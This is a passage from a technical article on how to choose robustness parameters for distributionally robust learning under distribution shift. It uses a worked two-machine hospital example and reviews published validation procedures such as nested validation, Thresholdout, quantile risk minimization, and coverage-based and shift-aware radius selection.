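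But if the second machine is off by 2 instead, the loss is 1.248, compared with 0.778 for ERM. Ignoring both machines would give a lower loss. The model's robustness is narrow because it resists errors in the first machine by depending more on the second, so every increase in the radius raises the loss in the last column.

The tuned model can still beat ERM when the second machine shifts. If both machines are off by 2 in the same direction, its loss is 1.61 and ERM's is 2.11, because the protection on the first machine still helps. Tuning does the most damage when a different shift happens instead of the one the modeler prepared for.

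### Protecting every direction equally

One could try to fix this with a set that treats both machines alike. Let it contain every pair of offsets with $a^2+b^2\le r^2$. The worst case then adds $r^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the unshifted loss, which is the familiar ridge regression penalty on the size of the weights. The best weights are $1/(3+r^2)$ each, and the loss becomes

$$\frac{(1+r^2)^2+2+(a+b)^2}{(3+r^2)^2}.$$

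Only the sum of the offsets matters, because the two weights are equal. The radius with the lowest loss at a given hospital is $|a+b|/\sqrt{2}$. Three possible validation hospitals have offsets of (2, 2), (2.83, 0) and (2, −2). Each shift has length 2.83, so all three hospitals are equally far from the original one in Wasserstein distance.

| Validation shift | Selected radius | Each weight | Loss under (2, 2) | Loss under (2.83, 0) | Loss under (2, −2) |
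|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 1/11 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.686 |
| (2.83, 0) | 2 | 1/7 | 0.878 | 0.714 | 0.551 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 1/3 | 2.111 | 1.222 | 0.333 |

Three shifts of equal size but different directions lead to three different radii, one of which is zero. Li and colleagues based their comparison of DRO and robust satisficing on this distinction between size and direction. If the offsets at the validation hospital cancel, the modeler will conclude that robustness is unnecessary. At a target where the offsets add up, the resulting model has a loss of 2.111, more than twice the loss from ignoring the machines. The opposite mistake is milder here, since using a radius of 2.83 when the offsets cancel raises the loss from 0.333 to 0.686.

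A round set keeps the modeler from favoring one machine by assumption, but a radius tuned on one shift can still fail on another because it depends on the direction of the validation shift relative to the model's weights.

### One number for a whole matrix

Both sets are special cases of a more general one. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study linear models in which each environment adds a random shift to the inputs. They describe the possible shifts with a matrix *M*, which limits the average squared shift in every direction. For the two machines, their formula for the best weights reduces to

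$$w=\left(M+\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\right)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the set that protects only the first machine, *M* has $r^2$ in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. For the round set, *M* has $r^2$ in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. With two inputs, *M* has three numbers the modeler could choose separately, and with 20 inputs it has 210. Tuning a radius on a validation environment sets only the overall scale of *M*, and the modeler's assumptions determine the rest.

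Kostin and colleagues point out that existing methods often set *M* to the average squared shift among the training environments times a multiplier, which is the robustness parameter. If the training environments don't differ in some direction, *M* is zero in that direction whatever the multiplier is.

The data may also not determine the right response to a new shift. So far, an offset in the second machine has been pure measurement error. Suppose instead that the second input partly causes the disease, so that severity rises when it rises. With suitable noise, data from the original hospital would look the same in both cases, and so would data from a validation hospital where only the first input shifts. But when the second input shifts, the model should rely on it less if the shift is measurement error, and keep using it if the input partly causes the disease.

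Kostin and colleagues respond by minimizing the worst loss over both the shifts and all the explanations that fit the training environments. They prove that, in their linear model, existing robust methods fall short of the best achievable result when several explanations fit the data. In experiments with gene-expression data, those methods fell further behind as a larger share of the test data came from unseen environments. The modeler still has to supply *M*, the upper limit on the future shift.

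### One environment is one draw of a shift

The losses in the two tables are exact, so a validation hospital with a million patients would lead to the same radii. More patients would only make the measurement of that hospital's loss more precise, and the sample size for learning about other hospitals is the number of hospitals.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a rough formula for how much independent evidence grouped data contain. With *N* records in groups of about *m*, and a correlation ρ between records from the same group, the effective sample size is

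$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

In one example, 600 short brain recordings come from 30 people, 20 from each. Recordings from the same person have a correlation of 0.6, so the 600 count as about 48 independent recordings. The same calculation applies to a validation set. If the losses of patients in the same hospital have a correlation of 0.05, then 10,000 patients from one hospital count as about 20 independent patients. The same number spread evenly over 20 hospitals counts as about 385.

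Learning theory separates the two kinds of sample size as well. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, bound a model's expected loss on a new environment when training and future environments are independent draws from one distribution. Besides the training loss and terms for the complexity of the model, their bound contains two sampling errors, which add up to

$$c\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right),\qquad c=3\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

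Here *n* is the number of environments and *m* is the number of examples in each, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. At δ = 0.05, with five environments of 1,000 examples each, the first error is 0.06 and the second is 1.82. The loss in this theorem can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, and collecting more examples from the same five environments wouldn't change that. Reducing the second error to 0.1 would take about 1,660 environments. These bounds are pessimistic, but other results also depend on both the number of environments and the number of examples in each. For example, *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) requires a minimum for both.

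The example of the two machines shows the effect without any pessimistic assumptions. Suppose each hospital's offsets *a* and *b* are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With a round set, the radius that is best on average over all hospitals is exactly 2, and its expected loss is 0.714. The modeler doesn't know this and picks the radius with the lowest average loss over the available validation hospitals. Each hospital has unlimited patients and the grid of radii is very fine, so the only source of error is the limited number of hospitals.

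| Validation hospitals | Middle 80% of selected radii | Expected loss at the low end | Expected loss at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 to 3.29 | 1.186 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 1.13 to 2.72 | 0.829 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 1.40 to 2.53 | 0.764 | 0.733 |
| 50 | 1.74 to 2.25 | 0.722 | 0.719 |

With one validation hospital, the result can easily be close to ERM, whose expected loss is 1.222. Using five hospitals removes most of the loss from a bad choice, which is somewhat encouraging. But the example has only one parameter to set and assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the validation hospitals. If the target's offsets follow a different pattern, adding more hospitals like the validation ones makes the choice more stable but doesn't make it suit the target better.

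### Why the best score is too optimistic

Sampling error matters when the validation set is small, and choosing the best of many candidates makes it worse. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of seven percentage points, roughly what 32 examples give. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, so the winner will appear about 93% accurate. In practice the bias is smaller, because candidates scored on the same examples share many of their mistakes, but it still grows with the number of candidates.

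The bias affects the choice of parameter as well as the reported score. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each from a known distribution. On each dataset, they used an optimizer to adjust a classifier's hyperparameters to reduce its cross-validation error. That error kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose as the optimizer began to fit noise in the sample. They report that on standard benchmarks, the effects of this overfitting are often as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

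They also argue that low variance matters at least as much as unbiasedness in a selection score. The score's lowest point only has to be near the lowest point of the true loss, so a score that is wrong by the same amount for every candidate still identifies the best one. This may help explain why leave-one-environment-out validation doesn't reliably beat training-environment validation. It estimates something closer to the right quantity, but the estimate is very noisy when there are few environments.

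Narrow robustness is a form of overfitting in which the modeler fits chance features of a sample of hospitals rather than of a sample of patients. A larger validation set, the usual defense, helps only if it contains more hospitals.

### Combining several environments

A modeler with several validation environments can combine their scores in different ways, such as averaging the losses or taking the worst one. For the three hospitals with shifts of (2, 2), (2.83, 0) and (2, −2), the average loss is lowest at a radius of 2. The worst loss always occurs at (2, 2), so minimizing it gives a radius of 2.83, and the other two hospitals have no influence on the choice.

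Some evidence supports choosing a parameter by its average score on held-out environments. Li, Gouk and Hospedales trained linear classifiers on six benchmarks, five of them with image features from a fixed network, and varied only the strength of the penalty on the weights. The best penalty for a new environment was always stronger than the best one for new examples from known environments. Choosing the penalty by averaging gave 45.4% accuracy on a wildlife-camera dataset, compared with 38.8% for training-environment validation. On another dataset the figures were 74.3% and 70.6%, and on a third the two methods were about equal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found no such advantage, which Li, Gouk and Hospedales attribute to noise from tuning many settings of a neural network with few trials. Their result suggests that averaging is more useful when there is only one parameter and the modeler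 can search it thoroughly.

An average loss can hide very poor results in a minority of environments, while the worst case may reflect a single unusual environment. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise. It treats a model's loss as a random quantity that varies across environments and minimizes its α-quantile, the level that the loss stays below in a share α of environments. This is the median at α = 0.5 and the worst case at α = 1. If future environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, α is roughly the probability that a new environment's loss will be below that level. The modeler can then choose this robustness parameter in advance by deciding what share of new environments should fall below the level, such as nine hospitals out of ten.

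This works quite well with many environments. Eastwood and colleagues trained on 243 cameras from the WILDS wildlife-camera data and tested on 48 others. With α = 0.9, the loss at the 90% quantile of test cameras was 1.81, compared with 2.73 for ERM, and the average loss was also lower. On a molecular dataset with 44,930 training environments, α = 0.99 reduced the worst test loss from 16.04 to 7.16, while the average rose only from 0.051 to 0.053.

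Estimating extreme quantiles takes many environments. Eastwood and colleagues prove that their estimate of α becomes exact only as the number of environments grows, and they say that four or six are too few to compare tail performance meaningfully. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) assumes that environments are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Under that assumption, a model fixed in advance has a one in five chance of doing worse in a new environment than in all four earlier ones. Getting that chance down to 5% takes 19 earlier environments.

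Exchangeability is also a strong assumption. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that it rarely holds exactly, for instance because hospitals share funders and suppliers. They suggest labeling data from 100 randomly chosen American hospitals before training a model for the whole country. That would make α trustworthy, but it would be expensive and wouldn't cover hospitals in other countries or later changes.

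No way of combining scores can make up for a direction of shift that is missing from the environments. One dataset that Eastwood and colleagues use contains handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to tell low digits from high ones. Color gives the right answer 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the target. Shape gives the right answer 75% of the time everywhere. A model that uses only color beats one that uses only shape in both training environments, so it has the higher mean and the higher minimum. Its mean minus one standard deviation is also higher, at 80% to 75%.

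Subtracting more than two standard deviations would switch the choice to shape, because color is less consistent. The method of Eastwood and colleagues has a similar effect as α approaches 1, because it smooths the observed losses into a curve whose tail extends beyond the worst observed loss. When they started from a model trained with ERM, their method reached 71.4% on the target, compared with 27.9% for ERM alone. This works only if the small difference between the known environments is a clue to the large difference in the target.

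### Nested validation

The best validation score overestimates, on average, how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of the parameter. To avoid this bias, Cawley and Talbot treat the choice as part of training and repeat it from scratch every time the model is fitted to new data.

In nested leave-one-environment-out validation with five hospitals, the modeler sets one hospital aside and selects a parameter by running the ordinary leave-one-environment-out procedure on the other four. The modeler then trains a model on those four with the selected value and scores it on the hospital set aside. Repeating this for each hospital gives five scores, each from a hospital that was not used to select the parameter for that score.

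The inner loop should split the data in the same way as the outer one. If the inner loop mixes patients from all four hospitals, it selects a parameter for new patients in known hospitals, and the outer loop then tests that parameter on a new hospital. *Machine learning models for Si nanoparticle growth in nonthermal plasma* (2025) describes models that had to work for temperatures, silicon clusters and colliding particles missing from the training data, so the outer loop held out one of these at a time. Preliminary tests indicated that splitting the data the same way in the inner loop improved results on unseen clusters and particles.

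The main drawback is the amount of computation. Five outer and four inner splits with 20 candidates require 5 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 405 fits by Baygin and colleagues' formula. Choosing the parameter for the final model from all five hospitals takes another 101. Each inner choice also uses only four hospitals, and each candidate trains on three, so the result may somewhat underestimate how well the procedure performs with all five.

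The modeler should also look at the five selected parameters. If they are close together, the choice at least doesn't depend on which hospital is held out. If they range from zero to the top of the grid, as the three validation shifts in the example would suggest, average performance doesn't show that the hospitals need different amounts of protection. Either way, the scores describe only these hospitals. Baygin and colleagues write that, in a study with three centers, holding out each in turn gives three useful experiments but can't characterize all possible centers.

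### A final test on another kind of shift

Nested validation rotates through the same collection of shifts, so it may never reveal that a parameter works only on shifts of that kind. A final test environment can reveal this if it differs from the training data in a way those shifts don't, and if the modeler doesn't look at it before fixing the parameter.

A final test should use a different kind of shift from the one used for tuning. In a hospital where the first machine is off by 2.5, the model with radius 2 has a loss of 0.473, compared with 1.028 for ERM. In a hospital where the second machine is off by 2, the same model has a loss of 1.248, compared with 0.778 for ERM. Only the second test could give the modeler a reason to reconsider the radius. With real data, a modeler might tune on another region and test on a later year, or tune on new equipment and test on a different mix of patients.

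Reserving an environment for testing leaves less data for training. With five hospitals, reserving one removes a fifth of the evidence about how hospitals differ. A good test result supports the parameter only for the kind of shift in that environment. A bad result shows that the parameter works for too narrow a range of shifts, but not which value would work better. If the modeler responds by tuning again, the test environment has become a validation environment.

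### Limits on reuse

The simplest protection is to cap the number of evaluations on the held-out data, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, but a modeler may then reach the cap before finishing the search.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a way to allow many more. The modeler never sees the held-out data and sends each question, such as the accuracy of a model, to an algorithm called Thresholdout. It works in these steps:

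1. Compute the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, return the training answer. The modeler learns only that the two agree.
3. If they differ by more, return the held-out answer with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is gone, stop answering.

Most replies reveal almost nothing about the held-out data, so the modeler can't easily overfit to its chance patterns. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of questions on which the modeler has overfitted grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this cap on overfitted questions as a limitation and proposes an alternative for a wider class of hypotheses.

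If Thresholdout compares training scores with scores from a shifted validation environment, the two will differ for nearly every candidate because the distributions differ, and the budget will soon run out. The modeler can avoid this by splitting the validation hospital's patients in two, exploring freely on one half and accessing the other only through Thresholdout. The proof allows this because the comparison data can be any additional dataset.

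A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only one distribution, from which the held-out examples are assumed to be drawn independently. With a single validation hospital, Thresholdout therefore prevents overfitting to the hospital's patients but not to its calibration. It would change nothing in the two-machine example, where the answers are already exact. To guard against overfitting to hospitals, each hospital would have to count as one example. Answering 20 questions to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would then take about 600 hospitals, even without the constants and the budget factor in the theorem.

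### Sets with several radii

A modeler can also use more than one parameter. Duan and colleagues use two penalty weights, one for X-shift and one for Y|X-shift. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, go further by dividing the space of possible data points into regions and giving the adversary a separate budget for moving data out of each region. Unused budget from one region can't be used in another.

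With several radii, there is no obvious smallest set that is large enough, because radii of 0.1 and 0.2 are neither smaller nor larger than radii of 0.2 and 0.1. Papagoudis and Boskos therefore fix the ratio between the radii first. They assume that the true distribution belongs to a known family, simulate many datasets from that family, and calculate how much movement is typically needed in each region to turn a dataset into the distribution that produced it. They then scale up all the radii together until the set contains the true distribution in the desired share of simulations.

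One study compared a single Wasserstein ball with a set defined by three regional radii for placing two fire stations in a long, narrow city, using 100 simulated datasets of 100 incidents each. The single ball needed a radius of 0.319, while the regional radii were 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. The regional set led to a lower true cost in 93% of the trials for one station and 68% for the other, so the shape of the set can matter even at the same level of confidence. But the incidents in each dataset came from the same distribution as the future ones, so the radii cover sampling error and not a lasting shift.

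Using validation environments to set several radii is harder. In the two-machine example, if each machine has its own radius with four candidate values, there are 16 combinations. With ten inputs there would be more than a million. The greater problem is that validating on a single hospital can lead back to the narrow model from the first table. If that hospital has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the best combination is a radius of 2 for the first machine and 0 for the second, which is the same model. This happens even though the modeler didn't assume that the second machine was reliable, because the validation data included no penalty for depending on it.

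The modeler would also need a hospital where the second machine has an offset. If the modeler averaged the loss over one hospital with offsets of (2, 0) and another with (0, 2), and searched a fine enough grid, they would choose a radius of about 1.41 for each machine and get weights of 1/5. The loss would then be 0.600 at each hospital, compared with 0.778 at each for ERM. The narrow model has a loss of 0.455 at one and 1.248 at the other.

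## How published methods obtain a validation shift

Many modelers have data from only one hospital, or need all their hospitals for training. To choose a robustness parameter, some researchers split their own data into parts that differ, and some validate on a later period. Others change the criterion, choosing the smallest radius whose worst-case loss is not exceeded on validation data, or estimate a plausible size of shift from variation within the data.

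### Splitting by outcome

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studied DRO with divergence balls. They call the right choice of divergence and radius an important open question, and suggest two heuristics for it. The first needs only the training data:

1. Sort the examples by outcome and cut them into five groups of equal size.
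2. Set aside 20% of each group for validation, and pool the remaining 80% for training.
3. Train a model for each candidate radius and type of divergence.
4. Calculate each model's average loss on the five validation sets separately.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss on its worst set.

This split can represent a change in the mix of outcomes, such as a future with many more severe cases, but not new kinds of input, because the training data still contain most of every group.

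The heuristic can also select a robust model when the differences between groups are only noise. Suppose the outcome is 0 in four groups and 10 in the fifth, and no input helps predict it. A model that always predicts the average, 2, has a squared error of 4 in four groups and 64 in the fifth. A model that always predicts 5 has a squared error of 25 in every group, so the heuristic selects it, even though the average error rises from 16 to 25. That choice is useful only if outcomes of 10 are about to become common.

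The second heuristic chooses the parameters on a small extra dataset from a group for which the model does worse than average. Duchi and Namkoong tested it on simulated data in which a hidden variable between 0 and 1 changed the relation between inputs and outcome, and low values were rarer. They trained on 1,000 examples and chose the parameters on 100 examples with the hidden variable at 0.5. The model did well at the rare extreme of 0, with little loss in average performance. Sorting by outcome gave a somewhat conservative model in the same simulation.

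This is a success on a Y|X-shift, but the extra data lay exactly halfway between the two extremes. The modeler therefore already had an example of a shift in the right direction, and only its size was wrong.

### Holding out the ends of each group

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, credit Duchi and Namkoong with the idea of splitting the training data to imitate a shift. Their method extends the group-based DRO of Sagawa and colleagues. The adversary can change each group's share of the data and move each image's internal representation (the numbers a neural network computes just before its final layer) a limited distance.

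One parameter, ε, sets that distance for every group. A group with *n* images gets a radius of ε/√n, since a small group is a less reliable picture of its own distribution. In the bird dataset, where the smallest group has 56 images and the largest 3,498, the smallest group's radius is about eight times as large. Jo and colleagues choose ε as follows:

1. Place the internal representations of the images along a line with t-SNE, a technique that puts similar items near each other.
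2. Rank the images within each group by their position on the line, and cut each group into fifths.
3. Hold out the top fifth, train on the other 80% with each candidate ε, and measure accuracy on the held-out images of the minority group.
4. Repeat this with the bottom fifth.
5. Keep the ε with the best minority-group accuracy across the two splits.

Here the training set contains no examples from the held-out end, so the model has to extrapolate. Among waterbirds on land, one end of the line contained mostly long-beaked birds and the other mostly short-beaked ones. The split can therefore represent a future in which some variation within a group extends beyond the range seen in training. But it covers only the one direction t-SNE finds, and it can't represent a feature that no training image has.

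Jo and colleagues tested their method on shifts that included features missing from a group's training photographs. In one test, none of the blond men in the training photographs wore glasses, but all of those in the test photographs did. Accuracy on the worst group was 72.1%, compared with 59.8% for the method of Sagawa and colleagues. In another test, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing, and worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 91.7% for Sagawa and colleagues' method. Splitting photographs without glasses cannot produce a shift to photographs with glasses, so the tuned model was robust to more than the shift used for tuning.

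This supports the training method more than the rule for choosing ε. When Jo and colleagues varied ε and held the other settings fixed, worst-group accuracy on both shifted test sets was clearly higher with a positive ε than with zero. It kept improving with larger values on the bird data, and the face data showed a similar trend, so a modeler who picked a large value without validation would also have done well. Jo and colleagues don't compare the ε they selected with the best one for the test shift. Their tuning grid also left out zero, so the procedure couldn't have selected a model without protection inside groups.

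The minority group can also be too small to give a precise score. A fifth of 56 images is about 11, so the two splits together contain only about 22 images from that group. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of accuracy measured on 22 images is more than eight percentage points.

### Searching for the most different split

For tabular data, *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* (2025) proposes a more deliberate search:

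1. Choose some summary statistics of a dataset, such as the mutual information between inputs and outcome, which measures how much the inputs reveal about the outcome.
2. Search for the division into training and test data that makes these statistics differ most between the two parts.
3. Train on one part and test on the other.

Because mutual information involves the outcome, the search can find parts of the data where the inputs predict the outcome less well. That can be a sign of a Y|X-shift, which a split based only on inputs isn't designed to detect. On real pairs of source and target datasets, the splits from this search differed much more than random ones and were often more realistic tests.

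Some splits still failed to predict performance on the real target. Generating synthetic data with the target's summary statistics corrected this, but a modeler without target data would have to guess those statistics. The proposal is meant for evaluating models. A modeler who used it to choose a radius would risk choosing one that is too large, since the most different split available may be more extreme than any later shift.

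### Validating on a later period

Dated records offer a more natural split, because the later part has already been through whatever changed in the meantime. Long (2025), in *Shift-Aware Gaussian-Supremum Validation for Wasserstein-DRO CVaR Portfolios*, uses such a split for an investor who wants the highest expected return subject to a limit on CVaR, here the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. With a Wasserstein ball of radius δ and tail level α, the worst-case CVaR of a portfolio with weights *x* is

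$$\text{CVaR}(x)+\frac{\delta}{\alpha}\,\lVert x\rVert.$$

The second term is a safety margin, and it is larger for concentrated portfolios. With δ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, it is 0.07 for equal holdings in eight assets and 0.20 for a single asset. The radius therefore determines how far below the limit the portfolio's CVaR has to stay. Long's procedure has five steps:

1. Compute one candidate portfolio for each radius on a grid, using the earlier data.
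2. Divide the later validation period into an early and a late part, and train a classifier to tell which part a day's returns came from.
3. Weight each validation day by the odds that it belongs to the late part, so that days resembling recent conditions count more.
4. For each candidate, add up the weighted CVaR, the safety margin for its radius and a margin for sampling error.
5. Keep the candidates whose total is within the risk limit, and choose the one with the smallest radius.

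The procedure makes no choice if no candidate passes or if a few days carry most of the weight. Long measures this concentration by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights, so four days with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 1.9 days.

The margin for sampling error covers all the candidates at once, which guards against a portfolio passing by luck just because many were tried. Long calculates the margin by treating blocks of consecutive days as units, since neighboring days tend to be similar.

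Long tested the method on simulated returns for eight assets, aiming to satisfy the robust risk limit in 90% of runs. When average returns fell and volatility rose by 70%, the method succeeded in 90% of runs. An older method that ignores both the shift and the dependence between days succeeded in 28%. Ordinary cross-validation with Long's weights also reached 90%, but took 190 seconds per run instead of 11. The weights therefore seem to explain most of the improvement under a shift, and the confidence margin mainly saves time.

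Unlike in the steps above, Long calculated each portfolio's radius in these experiments from a formula instead of selecting it from the grid. In describing the experiment, Long also places the shift in the test data but does not say how much of the new market the late validation days contained, and the method depends heavily on that. It can represent a change that is already under way, but not a crash that begins after the last validation day, and no weighting can produce a day worse than the worst one observed. Long notes that the guarantee requires accurate weights and that severe shifts may weaken it.

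### Choosing by coverage instead of loss

As with the covering radius, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the expected loss if the uncertainty set is large enough. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, choose the radius by checking whether the limit holds in practice:

1. Divide the validation outcomes into batches (50 batches of ten in their synthetic experiments).
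2. Starting from the smallest candidate radius, compute the decision and its worst-case expected loss.
3. Count a batch as covered if the decision's average loss on it is no higher than the worst-case figure.
4. Stop at the first radius that covers at least 90% of the batches. If none does, keep doubling the largest radius.

This rule and the usual rule of lowest validation loss can select different radii. Suppose a shop pays 1 for each unit it orders, plus a shortage cost for each unit it runs short. Weekly demand was always 50 in the training data. The uncertainty set allows any demand up to *r* units above or below 50, so the worst case is a demand of 50 + *r*. If the shortage cost is more than 1 per unit, the robust decision is to order 50 + *r* units, and the worst-case loss is the price of that order, 50 + *r*.

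In ten validation weeks, demand is 46, 48, 50, 50, 50, 52, 54, 55, 60 and 70. Each week counts as one batch.

| Radius | Units ordered and worst-case loss | Weeks covered | Average loss if a missing unit costs 4 | Average loss if a missing unit costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 of 10 | 66.4 | 132 |
| 5 | 55 | 8 of 10 | 63 | 95 |
| 10 | 60 | 9 of 10 | 64 | 80 |
| 20 | 70 | 10 of 10 | 70 | 70 |

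The coverage rule selects a radius of 10 whatever a shortage costs, because it counts how often the loss exceeds the limit but doesn't measure by how much. Minimizing validation loss selects 5 when shortages are cheap and 20 when they are expensive.

For the same reason, covering 90% of batches doesn't mean that the average loss is below the limit. At a radius of 10 the worst-case loss is 60, but one very bad week raises the average loss to 64 or 80. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that batch coverage doesn't show that the set contains the true distribution either. Their batches of ten outcomes also make the choice of radius somewhat noisy. If the true coverage is 90%, the standard error from 50 independent batches is about four percentage points, and stopping at the first radius that passes favors radii that pass by luck.

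In the stock-ordering problem that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe, a larger Wasserstein ball doesn't change the order, so validation loss can't be used to choose a radius. The coverage rule can still be used to choose one, because the worst-case loss rises with the radius. That higher worst-case loss is useful for setting a budget, but not for lowering costs. Zhou and colleagues find an exception when demand has a known maximum, where a large enough ball makes the best order jump to that maximum. Their main contribution is a way to reshape the ball using past prediction errors, which can also change the decision.

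The rule needs validation outcomes that already contain the shift. In the synthetic experiments, Zhou and colleagues drew them from the target distribution, which is a form of oracle validation. Their study of power cuts in Indianapolis is closer to normal practice. There they multiply a base radius by a factor between 0 and 8 and update the factor every month from coverage over the preceding 12 months. The factor rises by 1 if that coverage is 80% and falls by about 0.11 if it is 100%. Protection therefore increases quickly after losses exceed the limit and declines slowly afterwards. Because the updates rely on past coverage, a new kind of storm can affect the radius only after it has caused damage.

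### Estimating the size of the shift

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, estimate a radius from differences within the validation data. They work with models that give a set of possible answers instead of one. A 95% prediction set should contain the right answer 95% of the time. The standard method scores how badly each possible answer fits the model's prediction and includes every answer that scores below a cutoff calculated from held-out data.

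That works if future data have the same distribution. The robust version raises the cutoff until the sets would contain the right answer 95% of the time under every distribution in a divergence ball. The cutoff then depends on the radius. Cauchois and colleagues reason that future data could plausibly differ from today's as much as parts of today's data differ from one another:

1. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs, each a mix of inputs such as age and blood pressure.
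2. Along each direction, find the region where the sets contain the right answer least often, considering only regions with at least a chosen share of the examples, such as a third.
3. Raise the cutoff until the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time in the worst region, for 95% of the directions.
4. Calculate the radius of the divergence ball that would give the same cutoff.

A faster version replaces the random directions with a single one. It uses half of the validation data to find the direction in which the model's errors grow and the other half to set the cutoff.

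To see how the last step works, suppose that reaching 95% in the worst regions takes a cutoff that gives 99% over all the validation data. The chi-squared radius is then

$$\frac{(0.99-0.95)^2}{0.99\times 0.01}\approx 0.16.$$

The estimate measures how much protection the model needs in its weak regions, not the distance to the worst region. A region with a third of the examples has a chi-squared distance of 2 from the whole population, but a radius of 0.16 can still be enough to protect it. This is because the adversary in the ball puts extra weight on the cases the model gets wrong, while the region also contains many easy cases.

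Cauchois and colleagues tested the procedure on new versions of standard image collections. Other researchers had built these by following the original instructions as closely as they could, yet models did worse on them. Standard 95% prediction sets contained the right answer 88% of the time on the new CIFAR-10 images, and 90% sets contained it 80% of the time on the new ImageNet images. With an estimated radius, the sets contained the right answer more often on every collection and weren't much larger, both with random directions and with two ways of finding a single direction. This is encouraging because the real shift was probably nothing like a move to one region of the inputs.

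Moving to another region is an X-shift, so the estimate doesn't measure how far the relation between inputs and outcome might change. The resulting ball includes some Y|X-shifts, but the X-shifts determine their maximum size. Cauchois and colleagues left the model unchanged, so they didn't test whether the estimated radius works well for training with DRO.

The modeler must also choose the smallest share of examples that a region may contain. Smaller regions can have worse results, which leads to a larger radius, so this share is itself a robustness parameter. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) notes that a plausible size is often hard to choose. It suggests specifying which parts of the distribution may change, such as patients' ages or how often doctors order a test for patients of a given age and condition, and keeping the rest fixed. The worst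 case can then include a change in testing habits, which no region of the inputs would represent, but the modeler must still limit the size of the change.

Knowing how people collect the data can help set that limit. In *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) consider surveys in which new wording or a different interviewer changes people's answers. Their uncertainty set gives the adversary a total budget, and each changed answer uses part of it. They calibrate the set through a connection to hypothesis testing. When they knew the shift, the robust trees raised worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48% and average accuracy by up to 4.85%. They found similar improvements when the parameters behind the calibration were somewhat wrong.

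### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | Data needed | Main assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by outcome (Duchi and Namkoong) | Labeled source data | The mix of outcomes will change | Treats noisy extreme outcomes as a need for robustness |
| Hold out the ends of each group (Jo and colleagues) | Source data with group labels | Variation inside groups will go further | The shift has another direction, or the minority group is too small to score |
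| Search for the most different split (*Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts*) | A source table, plus target statistics for the synthetic version | Large differences in the statistics resemble the future shift | The split is more extreme than the future |
| Validate on a later period (Long) | Dated records with enough recent ones | Recent conditions will continue | Conditions change suddenly after the last record |
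| Choose by coverage (Zhou and colleagues) | Validation outcomes that contain the shift | Future outcomes will resemble them | Rare losses far exceed the limit |
| Estimate from weak regions (Cauchois and colleagues) | Source data kept out of training | The future is no harder than the weak regions | The relation between inputs and outcome changes |

The two-machine example shows how much the source of the validation data matters. Suppose severity and noise are normally distributed, and the modeler has unlimited data from the original hospital but none from any other. ERM's estimate is then the best one for every pair of readings, so validating on any split based on the readings will select a radius of zero, however different the two parts are.

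Splitting by severity leads to the same choice. In the most severe fifth of patients, the best equal weights are about 0.41 each, compared with 1/3 for ERM, and a larger radius reduces the sum of the weights. The procedure of Cauchois and colleagues would also estimate a radius of about zero, because the model's errors are equally large in every region.

All three procedures would therefore give no protection, although a hospital whose first machine is off by 2 needs a radius of 2 in the set that protects that machine. The original records don't show the problem because the machines there were always in calibration. Validation on a later period could reveal the need for protection only if a machine went out of calibration before the period ended.

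## Controlled experiments in which researchers built the shift

The procedures in the previous section rely on differences already present in a modeler's data. When researchers build a shift themselves, they know which feature a model should ignore and can check whether a validation protocol leads to a model that ignores it. Two studies from 2020 did this in detail, one with colored digits and the other with questions about photographs.

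### DomainBed

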